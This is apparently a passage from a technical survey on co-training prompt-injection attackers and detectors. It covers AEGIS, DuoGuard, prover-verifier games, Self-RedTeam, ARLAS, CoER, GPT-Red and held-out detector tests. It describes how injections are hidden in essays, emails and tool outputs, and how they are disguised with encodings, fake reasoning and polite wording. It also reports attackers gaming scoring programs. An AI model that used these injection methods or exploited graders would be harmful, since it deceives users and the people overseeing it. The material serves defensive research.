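A designer who can't retrain a model can still improve its prompt. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu et al., 2025) applied this idea to automated grading at National Taiwan University, where students had been hiding instructions in their essays to get full marks. One side of the system evolves hidden instructions, and the other evolves a prompt that tells GPT-4.1-mini how to recognise them.

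The attacker and defender each improve through written criticism. A language model reads a list of the current prompt's failures, explains what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. The system keeps earlier criticisms in a buffer to avoid repeating them, and carries the best few candidates forward. The attacker first evolves against the best current detection prompt, and then the defender evolves against the best payload found. The full run has eight cycles.

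The attacker's score is half the share of payloads that go undetected plus half the share of available marks gained. If an essay deserves 6 out of 10 and the payload raises it to 8, it has gained half the available marks. Because the two parts are added, a payload that goes undetected but doesn't raise the mark still earns nearly half the maximum. Multiplying the parts, as proposed earlier for the inserter, would close this loophole. The first payloads were of this sort, getting past a handwritten detection prompt 97 per cent of the time but gaining only 1 per cent of the available marks. By the sixth cycle, payloads almost always got past that prompt and won full marks.

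The defender's score is the average of its recall and its success rate on clean essays. Training used only 50 essays, all written by GPT and harmless until the attacker altered them. For the final test, Liu, Hsu and colleagues collected 143 real student essays whose injections had earned full marks undetected, and 100 clean ones.

| Detection method | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 64% | 9% |
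| Llama 3.1 Guard | 61% | 19% |
| AEGIS before training | 8% | 1% |
| AEGIS after 1 cycle | 68% | 9% |
| AEGIS after 4 cycles | 78% | 11% |
| AEGIS after 8 cycles | 84% | 11% |

These test attackers were independent, students with their own reasons to cheat. They had never encountered AEGIS, so they also couldn't adapt their attacks to it. A student who could try payloads against the finished prompt might do better.

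Most of the improvement came in the first cycle, which only brought AEGIS level with the handwritten prompt. The next seven cycles raised recall by 16 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 2. Some of this later gain may come from a lower threshold for reporting, because the evolved prompts tell the model to report an injection whenever it is unsure. In a course where few students cheat, a false-alarm rate of 11 per cent would mean that most of the accused students were honest.

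Liu, Hsu and colleagues also evolved the defender against a fixed set of attacks. It soon overfitted to them and ended with lower recall on the students' essays. This result agrees with DataSentinel's comparison, and in this study the test attacks did not come from the developers.

The evolved prompt did not work equally well on other models. After eight cycles with GPT-4.1-mini, it achieved 98 per cent recall on Gemini-2.5-flash but only 39 per cent on the smaller Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. When the researchers ran the game on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, recall reached 89 per cent after four cycles, compared with 21 per cent using the prompt from four cycles with GPT-4.1-mini. The smaller model could evidently do the task, but it needed different instructions. Replacing the model behind a finder will therefore probably mean repeating at least part of the training.

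### DuoGuard: a generator that writes hard examples

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents DuoGuard, a small classifier that detects harmful content, not injections. Its opponent writes ordinary prose, so it resembles an inserter more closely than DataSentinel's opponent does. Deng, Yang and colleagues wanted the classifier to work in English, French, German and Spanish, but they had far too few examples in the last three.

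Training starts with about 2.06 million labelled examples, 81 per cent of them in English. For each one, a generator with 8 billion parameters writes eight new versions in a chosen language, each of which should keep the original's label of harmful or harmless. A classifier with half a billion parameters then labels the new versions. Those it gets wrong are added to the training data, and the generator is trained to favour them over those it gets right. The classifier then retrains from scratch on all the data so far, which should keep it from forgetting earlier examples.

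The generator's reward is the classifier's loss on the correct label, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the generator's original behaviour. The penalty could help prevent mode collapse, because it discourages the generator from abandoning most of its range for one trick that works. Deng and colleagues prove that, with a suitable penalty, this game has an equilibrium and the two players converge on it. But the proof assumes that each player can adopt any probability distribution, while a real network can only adjust its weights. The working version also departs from the theory by training only on mistakes. The proof therefore does not guarantee that an inserter and a finder would converge.

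The generator also has to keep the label correct. If it turns a harmless question into a harmful one, the program will count the classifier's correct flag as a mistake and train the classifier to let such questions pass. Deng and colleagues use separate generator prompts for harmful and harmless examples, along with filtering. This is less of a problem with an inserter, because the program has a record of the inserted words and can test whether they work.

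Deng and colleagues measured performance with F1, which combines the share of harmful texts found with the share of flagged texts that are in fact harmful. On six outside benchmarks in English, DuoGuard averaged 74.9, compared with 63.4 for LlamaGuard3, a model 16 times its size. DuoGuard did worse than LlamaGuard3 on two of the six, XSTest and the OpenAI moderation set. Much of its lead comes from one benchmark, RTP-LX, where it scored 91.7 to LlamaGuard3's 48.5. Without RTP-LX, the averages would be 71.6 and 66.4.

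How much the game contributed to this is hard to determine because DuoGuard and LlamaGuard3 also differ in their ordinary training data. The game helped most clearly in languages with few examples, and only 13 per cent of the first batch of generated text was in English, so it was good at filling known gaps in the data. An inserter might likewise be most useful where existing collections have few payloads, for example in long legal documents.

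The benchmarks are independent of the generator, and Deng and colleagues removed any overlap with the training data, so the results show that DuoGuard handles unfamiliar examples. They don't show whether it resists an opponent who studies it, because the benchmarks are fixed collections and nobody attacked the finished classifier.

Deng and colleagues also used the examples generated against the original classifier to train two larger models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and average F1 in English rose slightly, to 75.7 and 76.2. Payloads from one finder's training might likewise be worth keeping to train the next.

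### Verifiers that train against convincing wrong answers

The opponent in a prover-verifier game argues its case openly and tries to get the verifier to accept it, unlike the opponents described so far, which try to go unnoticed. The verifier's role is therefore more like the judge's. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a prover and a verifier at OpenAI on grade-school math problems with known answers.

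A single prover model writes solutions in one of two roles, assigned at random. In the helpful role it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it. Any solution that fits the role scores higher than any that doesn't, so a sneaky prover can't raise its score with a persuasive correct answer. This is another version of the rule that an attack must be valid to earn points.

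The verifier is a smaller model that estimates whether a solution is correct. Each round, it first trains on a balanced mixture of solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, and then the prover trains against it. Including earlier provers should help the verifier keep detecting old tricks, and a finder could train on the output of earlier inserters for the same reason.

Kirchner and colleagues judge the result by two standards from the theory of proofs. Completeness means the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution a sneaky prover can produce. A finder would fail completeness by raising a false alarm and soundness by missing a payload.

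In Kirchner and colleagues' theory, the verifier moves first and the prover responds with its best strategy against it. A finder in public use is in the same position, because attackers can study it before they write anything. An equilibrium of this verifier-first game exists exactly when perfect completeness and soundness are possible, but this result holds only if the prover can be any function. Kirchner and colleagues do not claim that training real models will reach this equilibrium.

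The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds, and Kirchner and colleagues report that its robustness carried over to test attacks that differed from those in training. This is encouraging, but the test attackers came from the same family of models as the helpful prover. The definition of soundness covers only sneaky provers from that family, on the reasoning that a verifier needs to withstand only the models whose answers people ask for. That is sensible for checking an AI system's answers, but a document reviewer can't control who writes the hidden instructions.

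In later debate experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the model that looked for errors could be stronger than the model that made the decision. This is closer to how the finder and judge divide the work.

Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to check the solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately, even though the sneaky prover had trained only against a small model. An inserter might likewise learn to write payloads that a human judge would dismiss as harmless even when the finder quotes them correctly.

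## What attacker-defender self-play shows about training both sides at once

In the published systems closest to full co-training, the defender is a chatbot or an AI agent that learns to ignore attacks rather than report them. It earns the full reward if it ignores a payload and finishes the user's task without reporting what it found. A reviewer that did the same would fail, because its job is to report the payload.

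In an example from *CoER*, a user asked an agent to deal with an urgent email and buy light bulbs, and a planted notice told it to send out a phone number. The model bought the bulbs at every stage of training, but its response to the notice changed. The original model sent the number. After co-training, it identified the notice as phishing and refused to act on it. After a final stage of training, it ignored the notice without comment. This is a single case that the researchers picked afterwards as an illustration, but the rewards gave the model no reason to keep mentioning attacks.

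Findings about the attackers probably carry over to inserters, since both have to write text that steers a model and both can settle into a few tricks. The defenders' results are less informative about finders. An agent that summarises a contract can ignore every instruction in it with little harm, but a finder that treated every instruction as an attack would wrongly flag manuals and application forms. A finder also has to identify where a payload begins and ends, which the agent doesn't need to do. The payloads in these experiments mostly appeared in web pages, emails and search results, not in documents of several hundred pages.

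### Why training can go in circles

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a particular opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the best response to an opponent who always plays rock is to always play paper. The opponent's best response to paper is scissors, and the first player's best response to scissors is rock. If the players keep switching this way, each change beats the current opponent, but they cycle through the same three moves and neither gets better at the game.

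This game is at equilibrium when both players choose each move a third of the time. Each player then averages 0, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A strategy's exploitability is the amount a best response can win against it beyond the equilibrium result. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. If a player instead chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

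A finder's exploitability is the success rate of the best possible inserter against it. Nobody can compute this for a language model, but a developer can estimate a lower limit by freezing the finder, training a new inserter against it and measuring how often the inserter succeeds. It is only a lower limit because a better inserter might succeed more often.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle in prompt injection, where the attacker returns to an old attack pattern that the agent has forgotten how to resist. Unlike a rock-paper-scissors player, who can make only one move per round, a finder can learn to catch two kinds of payload at once. Its cycles would therefore come mainly from forgetting, which a designer can address.

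### What an equilibrium would guarantee

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* proves by contradiction that Self-RedTeam's defender answers every prompt safely at equilibrium. The defender scores −1, the lowest possible score, for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one. If one prompt produced an unsafe answer at equilibrium, an attacker could send only that prompt, and the defender would always score −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average score must be −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing every request. It would therefore gain by changing its strategy, which is impossible at equilibrium.

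The guarantee assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, and "safe" means only that the reward model rates the answer as safe. The working system also rewards correct formatting and keeping a request's meaning, so its game differs slightly from the one in the proof. Most importantly, the guarantee requires training to reach the equilibrium, which it evidently didn't. PAIR, the method that rewrites prompts, still succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time against the trained Qwen2.5-14B, down from 21.8 per cent. X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns of conversation, succeeded 66 per cent of the time, down from 76 per cent.

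The proof also depends on refusal being safe whatever the attacker does, and a finder has no equivalent response. Under the scoring rules proposed earlier, a finder that declares every document clean misses every payload but always scores 0, so the same reasoning would show only that a finder at equilibrium averages at least 0. Accusing every document isn't safe either, because each false accusation loses 3 points.

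### Keeping past opponents

In fictitious play, each player responds to the opponent's whole history instead of the latest move. If an opponent has played rock four times, paper three times and scissors three times, always playing paper would have earned 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points per round. As the history becomes more even, a player can gain less from any one move. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' move frequencies converge to an equilibrium, although their individual moves may keep changing.

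Fictitious self-play trains each side's neural network against a mixture of the other side's past strategies. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a more general method, keeps a collection of strategies for each side. It plays these strategies against one another and calculates a mixture for each side. It then trains a new strategy for each side to beat the other side's mixture, and adds it to that side's collection.

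Wang and colleagues' system, ARLAS, keeps a simple pool of past attackers. Its agent carries out tasks on simulated web pages and has access to invented private details, such as a password. The attacker adds text at a random line of the page. If the agent leaks private details, the attacker scores 1 and the agent −1. If the agent finishes its task, it scores 1 and the attacker −1. If it does neither, both score −1, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum, though Wang and colleagues describe it that way.

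The ARLAS agent trains against attackers drawn with equal probability from all versions so far. The attacker trains only against the newest agent, so it gets no reward for exploiting weaknesses the agent has already fixed. One drawback of drawing attackers equally is that the agent faces the newest attacker less often as the pool grows. By the fifteenth iteration, the newest attacker appears in only about one in 15 of the agent's training episodes.

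On unseen web tasks, the ARLAS agent leaked less than agents trained by rival methods, including a version of ARLAS without the pool. The evidence from AgentDojo, an unfamiliar benchmark, is weaker. ARLAS reduced attack success against Gemma3 12B from 6.3 to 5.4 per cent, while the version without the pool ended at 6.6 per cent. But an adapted version of SPAG, an earlier self-play method with no pool, also reached 5.4 per cent. The model already resisted most of these attacks before training, so the methods had little room to differ.

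*CoER* gives both sides a pool. Its defender carries out tasks with software tools, such as shopping and banking. The defender receives a reward of 1 for finishing the task safely and −0.2 for staying safe but failing the task. It loses 1 point if an attack succeeds, even if it finishes the task. The attacker receives 1 for a successful attack, or 0.05 for a failed attack in which every payload was correctly formatted.

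These values encourage the defender to keep working. Suppose that continuing leads to a successful attack with probability q and to safe completion otherwise. Continuing then earns (1 − q) − q on average, and giving up earns −0.2, so the defender should continue whenever q is below 0.6. If a leak would be serious, a designer would want a heavier penalty for a successful attack.

CoER keeps up to four past versions of each side ready as opponents. When a training task includes an attack, it chooses the opponents as follows:

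- 40 per cent of the time, the current attacker meets the current defender.
- 25 per cent of the time, a past attacker meets the current defender.
- 25 per cent of the time, the current attacker meets a past defender.
- 10 per cent of the time, the current defender meets an attack from a fixed template.

About a quarter of the training tasks contain no attack. A saved model can be used as an opponent only after it has played at least 32 scored rounds in each of seven groups of tasks, and models with higher average scores are more likely to be chosen. This keeps the opponents strong but doesn't ensure variety. The selection could drop an attacker that seldom wins but uses an unusual method, which a finder would need to see.

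An experiment with different pools measured attack success, in per cent, before the final stage of training.

| Past opponents in training | Attacks that beat the trained defender | Success of the trained attacker against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.48 | 57.40 |
| Past attackers only | 27.97 | 58.20 |
| Past defenders only | 27.55 | 63.10 |
| Both | 26.37 | 65.65 |

The pools made little difference to the defender. With both, it prevented only 25 more attacks out of 1,187 than with neither, and each row comes from a single training run. The attacker gained more, mostly from training against past defenders. It may therefore be worth keeping old finders for the inserter to train against, as well as old inserters for the finder.

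Some evidence also suggests that cycling isn't inevitable. When OpenAI tested saved attackers against saved defenders for *GPT-Red*, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every defender. The ARLAS agents and attackers also improved against fixed opponents. If training cycled, as in rock-paper-scissors, a later player would beat some earlier opponents and lose to others.

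### How attackers settle into a few tricks

Mode collapse can be severe when the defender stays fixed. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* compares an attacker trained against a fixed chatbot with one trained in self-play. GPT-4o sorted their attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed chatbot used a single tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, and kept returning to themes such as disinformation campaigns even when the requests it had to rewrite were about something else. No tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent of the self-play attacker's attacks. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, was 1.9 with the fixed chatbot and 4.6 in self-play.

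The attacker with a fixed opponent also became less faithful to the requests it was rewriting. The share of its rewrites that matched the original in being harmful or harmless fell to about 60 per cent. The attacker kept its high success rate partly by changing the request.

Self-play attackers that wrote their attacks without first reasoning in private produced the least varied attacks, even though their opponent kept changing. An inserter should probably reason about the document and the finder before it writes.

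The varied attacks seem to have helped the defender, but not on every test. For Qwen2.5-14B, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 37.2 per cent of the time after self-play and 50.5 per cent after training on fixed prompts. On the DAN collection, the rates were nearly the same, at 10.6 and 10.4 per cent.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, tackles mode collapse by training one attacker against many defenders. The attacker started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Each round of the game works like this:

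1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly have put text, such as an email or a search result.
2. It gives the attacker a goal, for example to make the defender send private data to an outside address.
3. The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises it. It can repeat this a limited number of times.
4. The attacker submits its final version. If the attack breaks the rules, it scores 0.
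5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program checks whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender finished its task, and then updates both models.

Testing drafts makes the attacker stronger. In a trial with an attacker that had no special training, repeatedly revising one attack worked better than making the same number of independent attempts. *CoER* reports a similar effect from feedback. Its attacker succeeded against the original model 38.75 per cent of the time when it could see its earlier attempts and the defender's actions, and 29.57 per cent of the time when it could not. An inserter could also test drafts on the finder, but the finder would have to search a long document again for each draft.

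In early experiments with a single defender, OpenAI's attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training only the attacker produced attackers that did well mainly against the defender they had trained with and were more likely to collapse, although *GPT-Red* gives no figures for this. Using many defenders with different strengths makes it harder for one trick to beat them all.

OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each defender. But an attacker that used only one trick per defender would produce the same result, so the test doesn't show how varied its attacks on any single defender were.

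The measure of variety used for ARLAS has a similar problem. The average distance between the embeddings of its attacks increased during training, but Wang and colleagues calculated it over the attacks from every version of the attacker so far, so it could increase even if each new version had just one new trick. Such a pool of attacks would still be useful for a finder that trains against all of it.

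An attacker may also learn to exploit faults in the scoring program. In one of OpenAI's tasks, the defender's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the scoring program counted as a violation. *GPT-Red* describes exploiting such ambiguous cases as a common trick of its attackers. An inserter could score points in the same way, with sentences that the program records as payloads but a user would consider harmless. Designers should therefore read a sample of the inserter's winning payloads, especially when its success rate suddenly rises.

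### Training on weaker attacks and testing on stronger ones

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It measured how often each attack succeeded against a defender model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each broad type of task, such as web search, and left out all agentic coding tasks, in which a model uses a range of tools to work on software.

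On these held-out attacks, GPT-5.6's success rate as a defender rose above 50 per cent and reached 89 per cent on some. At the lower rate, many attacks could still succeed, although no model can score 100 per cent on some of the tests because of labelling errors and ambiguous cases.

The weak-strong split tests whether a defence extends to harder attacks from the same attacker, but not whether it extends to a different attacker. The same split would be easy to make for a finder, since the training program already records how often the finder misses each inserter's payloads. However, the finder would then never train on the hardest payloads.

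The largest improvement that *GPT-Red* reports is on fake-reasoning attacks, which imitate the target model's reasoning so that it mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent. This comparison can't isolate the effect of self-play, because the two models differ in many ways. The test attacks also came from one of OpenAI's trained attackers, and the company had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.6 may well have been trained on attacks of this kind. The result shows that OpenAI fixed a known weakness, but it provides little evidence about how well GPT-5.6 resists unfamiliar attacks.

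OpenAI also ran two tests based on a 2025 prompt-injection competition, which are easy to confuse because they use the same scenarios.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Could the attacker adapt to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks on the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red | Yes | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Replay of the competition's attacks | People | No | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |

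Neither test used an independent attacker that could adapt to GPT-5.6. The attacker in the test with new attacks could adapt, but it was the same model that had supplied GPT-5.6's training attacks. The replay used attacks that independent attackers had written for other models.

### Co-training, then learning from demonstrations

*CoER* shows more clearly what co-training adds, because it reports results before and after a further stage of training. In that stage, two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed the tasks while attackers saved from the co-training tried to mislead them. The researchers kept only the runs in which the model finished the task and resisted every attack. They added some successful runs without attacks and fine-tuned the co-trained defender on the combined 5,760 examples.

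The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on three tests. The first uses a frozen attacker from CoER's training, which still adapts to the defender's actions during a task. The other two are external benchmarks. In AgentLAB, GPT-5.4 writes the attacks and may revise each one once. InjecAgent uses fixed payloads.

| Test | Original model | After co-training | After demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
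| CoER's own attacker | 41.3 | 25.8 | 0.2 |
| AgentLAB | 37.4 | 15.8 | 14.1 |
| InjecAgent, ordinary payloads | 7.5 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| InjecAgent, enhanced payloads | 22.7 | 17.4 | 2.0 |

Co-training alone left the defender fairly weak against CoER's own attacker. Training only the defender, on fixed attack templates, reduced attack success to 31.0 per cent, and co-training with pools did only about 5 percentage points better. Adding the demonstrations removed nearly all of the remaining failures.

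A separate experiment shows that co-training still contributed to that final result. It varied which model received the demonstrations and which attacks the teachers faced, but kept the number of demonstrations the same. The figures are again percentage success rates for CoER's own attacker.

| Model before the demonstrations | Teachers faced fixed attacks | Teachers faced co-trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
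| Original model | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| Co-trained model | 9.0 | 0.25 |

The original model fell for 6.0 per cent of attacks after learning from teacher models that had faced co-trained attackers, compared with 25.8 per cent for co-training alone. This defender had never trained against an adapting attacker itself, so the attackers may have been the most valuable product of co-training on this test. But the test attacker came from the same training process, so the demonstrations had prepared the defender for this kind of opponent. Some of the gain must also come from the teachers' own ability. GLM-5.2, which supplied about four-fifths of the demonstrations, fell for only 0.4 per cent of the attacks when tested as a defender.

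A finder could learn from demonstrations in a similar way. A stronger model would review documents altered by saved inserters, and the program would keep only the reports that quoted the right span. The finder would then learn from complete examples of a good search and explanation, whereas a score at the end of a round shows only whether its report was right.

### Why the gains did not carry over equally

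Designers should be careful with this method because the demonstrations reduced successful attacks on AgentLAB only from 150 to 134 out of 949, a difference that could be due to chance. Co-training had more than halved attack success there. The finished defender stopped almost every attack from CoER's own attacker, but GPT-5.4 could still defeat it about one time in seven, so results against CoER's attacker alone would overstate its robustness.

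One explanation is that the demonstrations mainly taught the defender to handle the habits of the saved attackers. The defender did learn more than the wording of particular payloads, because the success rate of InjecAgent's enhanced attacks fell from 17.4 to 2.0 per cent even though the training had excluded InjecAgent's cases and payloads. But those attacks all begin with the same fixed text telling the model to override its instructions. A defender could learn to resist such blunt demands in general and still fail against an attacker that revises its approach.

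AgentLAB differs from the training both in its attacker and in the goals of its attacks, which are of kinds the defender had not met at any stage. CoER's experiments don't separate the effects of these two differences. The demonstrations did raise the share of AgentLAB tasks that the defender finished safely, from 70.4 to 77.1 per cent. For training a finder, the difference in goals is a reason to vary the inserter's goals as well as its wording, and to measure the two effects separately.

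The CoER researchers also tried to estimate how exploitable the finished defender was by freezing it and continuing to train one of the co-trained attackers against it. The attacker's success rate began at 0.36 per cent, peaked at 0.59 per cent and then fell back to between 0.19 and 0.35 per cent. These low rates may partly reflect an attacker that had stopped learning rather than a strong defender. Even at its peak, the attacker succeeded only seven times in the test, and an attacker that wins this rarely gets little reward to learn from. The AgentLAB result also shows that a different attacker could do much more damage, at least with other goals.

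The researchers also gave four saved attackers two attempts each at every test case. The first attempt succeeded in 0.25 per cent of cases, but at least one of the eight succeeded in 4.97 per cent. Someone hiding instructions in a public document can often submit several versions, so a finder's recall on single attempts would overstate its protection against a persistent attacker.

*CoER* also acknowledges as a limitation that its attacker and defender started from the same base model, Qwen3.5-9B. Attackers built on other models might expose weaknesses that its attacker misses. The other systems have much the same limitation. Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both roles, ARLAS starts both sides from the same model, and OpenAI trained GPT-Red, which is built on GPT-5.5, against other GPT models.

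If the inserter and finder share a base model, the finder may also be poor at recognising some payloads that the inserter rarely writes, and the training score would not reveal this. The AgentLAB result fits this concern, because GPT-5.4 comes from a different model family than CoER's defender, but the new goals could also explain it. A cleaner test would freeze the trained finder and change only the inserter's model family, keeping the documents, goals and number of attempts the same. If recall fell sharply, the finder would have learned to recognise the original inserter's payloads better than injected instructions in general.

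## Testing on encodings, phrasings and documents the finder has not seen

Testing a finder against an inserter from another model family would show whether the finder's recall falls, but not why, because the new inserter's payloads might differ in wording, purpose and placement at once. A tester has to change one of these at a time to find the cause.

### Six ways a payload can be new

| What is new | Example | What the finder needs |
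|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Look-alike symbols in place of letters | A program that restores the plain text, or the ability to decode it |
| Wording | A polite editorial note instead of a blunt command | Recognition that the passage instructs an AI system |
| Language | A Portuguese instruction in an English contract | A good enough grasp of the language |
| Placement | A footnote instead of the last page | A search that covers every part of the document |
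| Purpose | Leaving out a penalty clause instead of praising a paper | A comparison with what the user asked for |
| Host document | Court filings, after training on scientific papers | Knowledge of what is normal in such documents |

A program can undo many encodings before the finder reads the document. It can replace look-alike symbols with ordinary letters, delete invisible characters and decode standard computer formats. The finder then receives the payload in plain words, so it doesn't matter whether its training included that encoding. This approach doesn't work for new wording, because a program would have to recognise a polite payload before it could rewrite it bluntly.

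A finder may also miss an encoded payload because it can't decode the text, rather than because it read the instruction and judged it harmless. A tester can tell these failures apart by asking the finder to decode harmless sentences in the same encoding. If it can't, more practice with payloads probably won't help much, and the designer should extend the cleaning program or use a stronger model. These payloads are dangerous when the target system can decode them but a smaller finder can't. If the target system can't decode them either, they do no harm, and the steering test described earlier would reject them.

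Published tests seldom separate these six kinds of novelty. Most of them change the source of the examples, which alters several things together.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much detectors benefit when their test examples come from the same sources as their training examples. The study uses 18 datasets with 105,000 examples, 47 per cent of them malicious. The malicious examples include payloads in emails or tool outputs, attempts to extract passwords, direct requests for harmful help, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot break its rules. The detectors are linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processes a text.

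The main measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless texts score 0.5 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in five of the six pairs of one attack and one harmless text, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

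In ordinary cross-validation, the tester shuffles all the examples and splits them into five parts. The tester trains the detector on four parts and scores it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has served as the test. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the tester trains the detector on every dataset except one and scores it on that one, repeating this for each dataset.

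With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. The probe therefore ranked about 4 pairs in 1,000 wrongly in the first test and 88 in the second. Across four models, the drop in AUC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. Part of the drop may come from pooling scores from separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. But accuracy on individual datasets fell too. On one dataset, it was 94.5 per cent when training included other examples from that dataset and 69.1 per cent when it did not. On another, it fell only from 97.9 to 96.7 per cent.

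The next table gives the Llama probe's results on five datasets when training excluded them.

| Dataset left out | Contents | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Payloads in tool responses | 98.9% |
| LLMail | Payloads in emails | 71.4% |
| BIPIA | Mostly payloads in emails, tables and code | 63.1% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% |
| Enron | Harmless business emails | 82.6% |

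The probe therefore raised a false alarm on 17.4 per cent of the Enron emails. Its near-perfect result on InjecAgent does not hold for every model, since the probe built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of those attacks. The multilingual set comes closest to a test of new languages, but it differs from the other datasets in more than language.

### What the detectors had learned

Eleven of the 17 datasets in the hold-out test contain only attacks or only harmless texts. (Two of the original 18 share a source, so Fomin merged them.) A detector can do well on such a dataset by learning, for example, that anything resembling an Enron email is harmless. The training game prevents this shortcut because clean and altered documents come from the same collection. That wouldn't solve the whole problem, since accuracy still dropped by an average of 12.5 percentage points on five datasets with a more even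 mixture of attacks and harmless texts.

Fomin also looked for the features responsible, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each ideally stand for one concept. A feature's retention is its lowest weight when any one dataset is left out, divided by its weight when all are present. If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.4 without one dataset, its retention is 0.2, and it depends heavily on that dataset. Counting features with retention below 0.5 as dependent on particular datasets, 28 per cent of the 50 most heavily weighted features were dependent in Llama-3.1-8B, and 44 per cent were in Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure rises from 14 to 56 per cent as the cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

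These features may not cause the drop in performance, and Fomin does not claim that they do. Removing all 14 from the Llama probe changed AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated.

Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. They included giving small datasets more weight and training the detector to hide which dataset an example came from. Their effects on the overall hold-out result ranged from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7. Deleting the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identified the dataset gave the worst result, raising detection by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowering it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Deleting random directions had almost no effect, which suggests that the information identifying a dataset overlaps with the information identifying an attack. Penalising a finder for picking up the inserter's style might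 therefore also remove information it needs to find attacks.

Training on two injection datasets helped surprisingly little with the third. Average accuracy was 62.3 per cent when only the tested dataset was left out of training, and 61.6 per cent when all three were left out. Accuracy on LLMail was 9.9 points higher when the other two were also left out. Two datasets can share the label "indirect injection" and still have little in common that a detector learns to use, so a hold-out test for a finder should leave out particular inserters as well as attack families.

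### New subjects, formats and disguises

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) changed the test material in more specific ways. They trained three detectors: a word-counting classifier (TF-IDF) and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They also tested two ready-made injection detectors and two general safety classifiers. In the table, F1 runs from 0 to 1 and the other figures are percentages.

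| Detector | F1, ordinary test | F1, new subjects | Disguised attacks found | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Harmless reformatted texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.97 | 0.95 | 97 | 41 | 79 |
| DistilBERT | 0.98 | 0.89 | 99 | 47 | 78 |
| DeBERTa | 0.99 | 0.96 | 99 | 38 | 81 |
| ProtectAI | 0.90 | 0.91 | 91 | 22 | 45 |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.80 | 0.80 | 97 | 80 | 100 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 32 | 15 | 33 |
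| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.57 | 0.79 | 48 | 18 | 22 |

The ready-made detectors kept their default thresholds, while the three trained ones used 0.5, so comparisons across the groups are rough.

The new subjects were medicine, law, finance and computer code. DistilBERT found only 43.5 per cent of attacks phrased in the vocabulary of code, with few false alarms. On legal text it found 99.2 per cent of attacks but flagged a quarter of harmless passages, though the false-alarm rate varied widely between training runs. Neither problem is visible in the overall F1 score. A finder could easily flag harmless passages in contracts too, because formal commands are normal there.

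The disguises were swapped letters, look-alike symbols and invisible characters. High scores on this test are little evidence that a detector can handle new encodings, because the training data for the first three detectors already contained all three disguises. The two general safety classifiers found few disguised attacks, but they had also found only 37 and 42 per cent of the attacks in the ordinary test, so disguise was not their main difficulty.

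Shire and Kim tested the effect of format by wrapping texts in a data format, padding them with other text or adding an official-looking prefix. The three trained detectors flagged about 80 per cent of the harmless texts. These came from the set of look-alikes, of which the same detectors had flagged 38 to 47 per cent before the changes, so format alone does not explain the 80 per cent, but it seems to have roughly doubled the false alarms.

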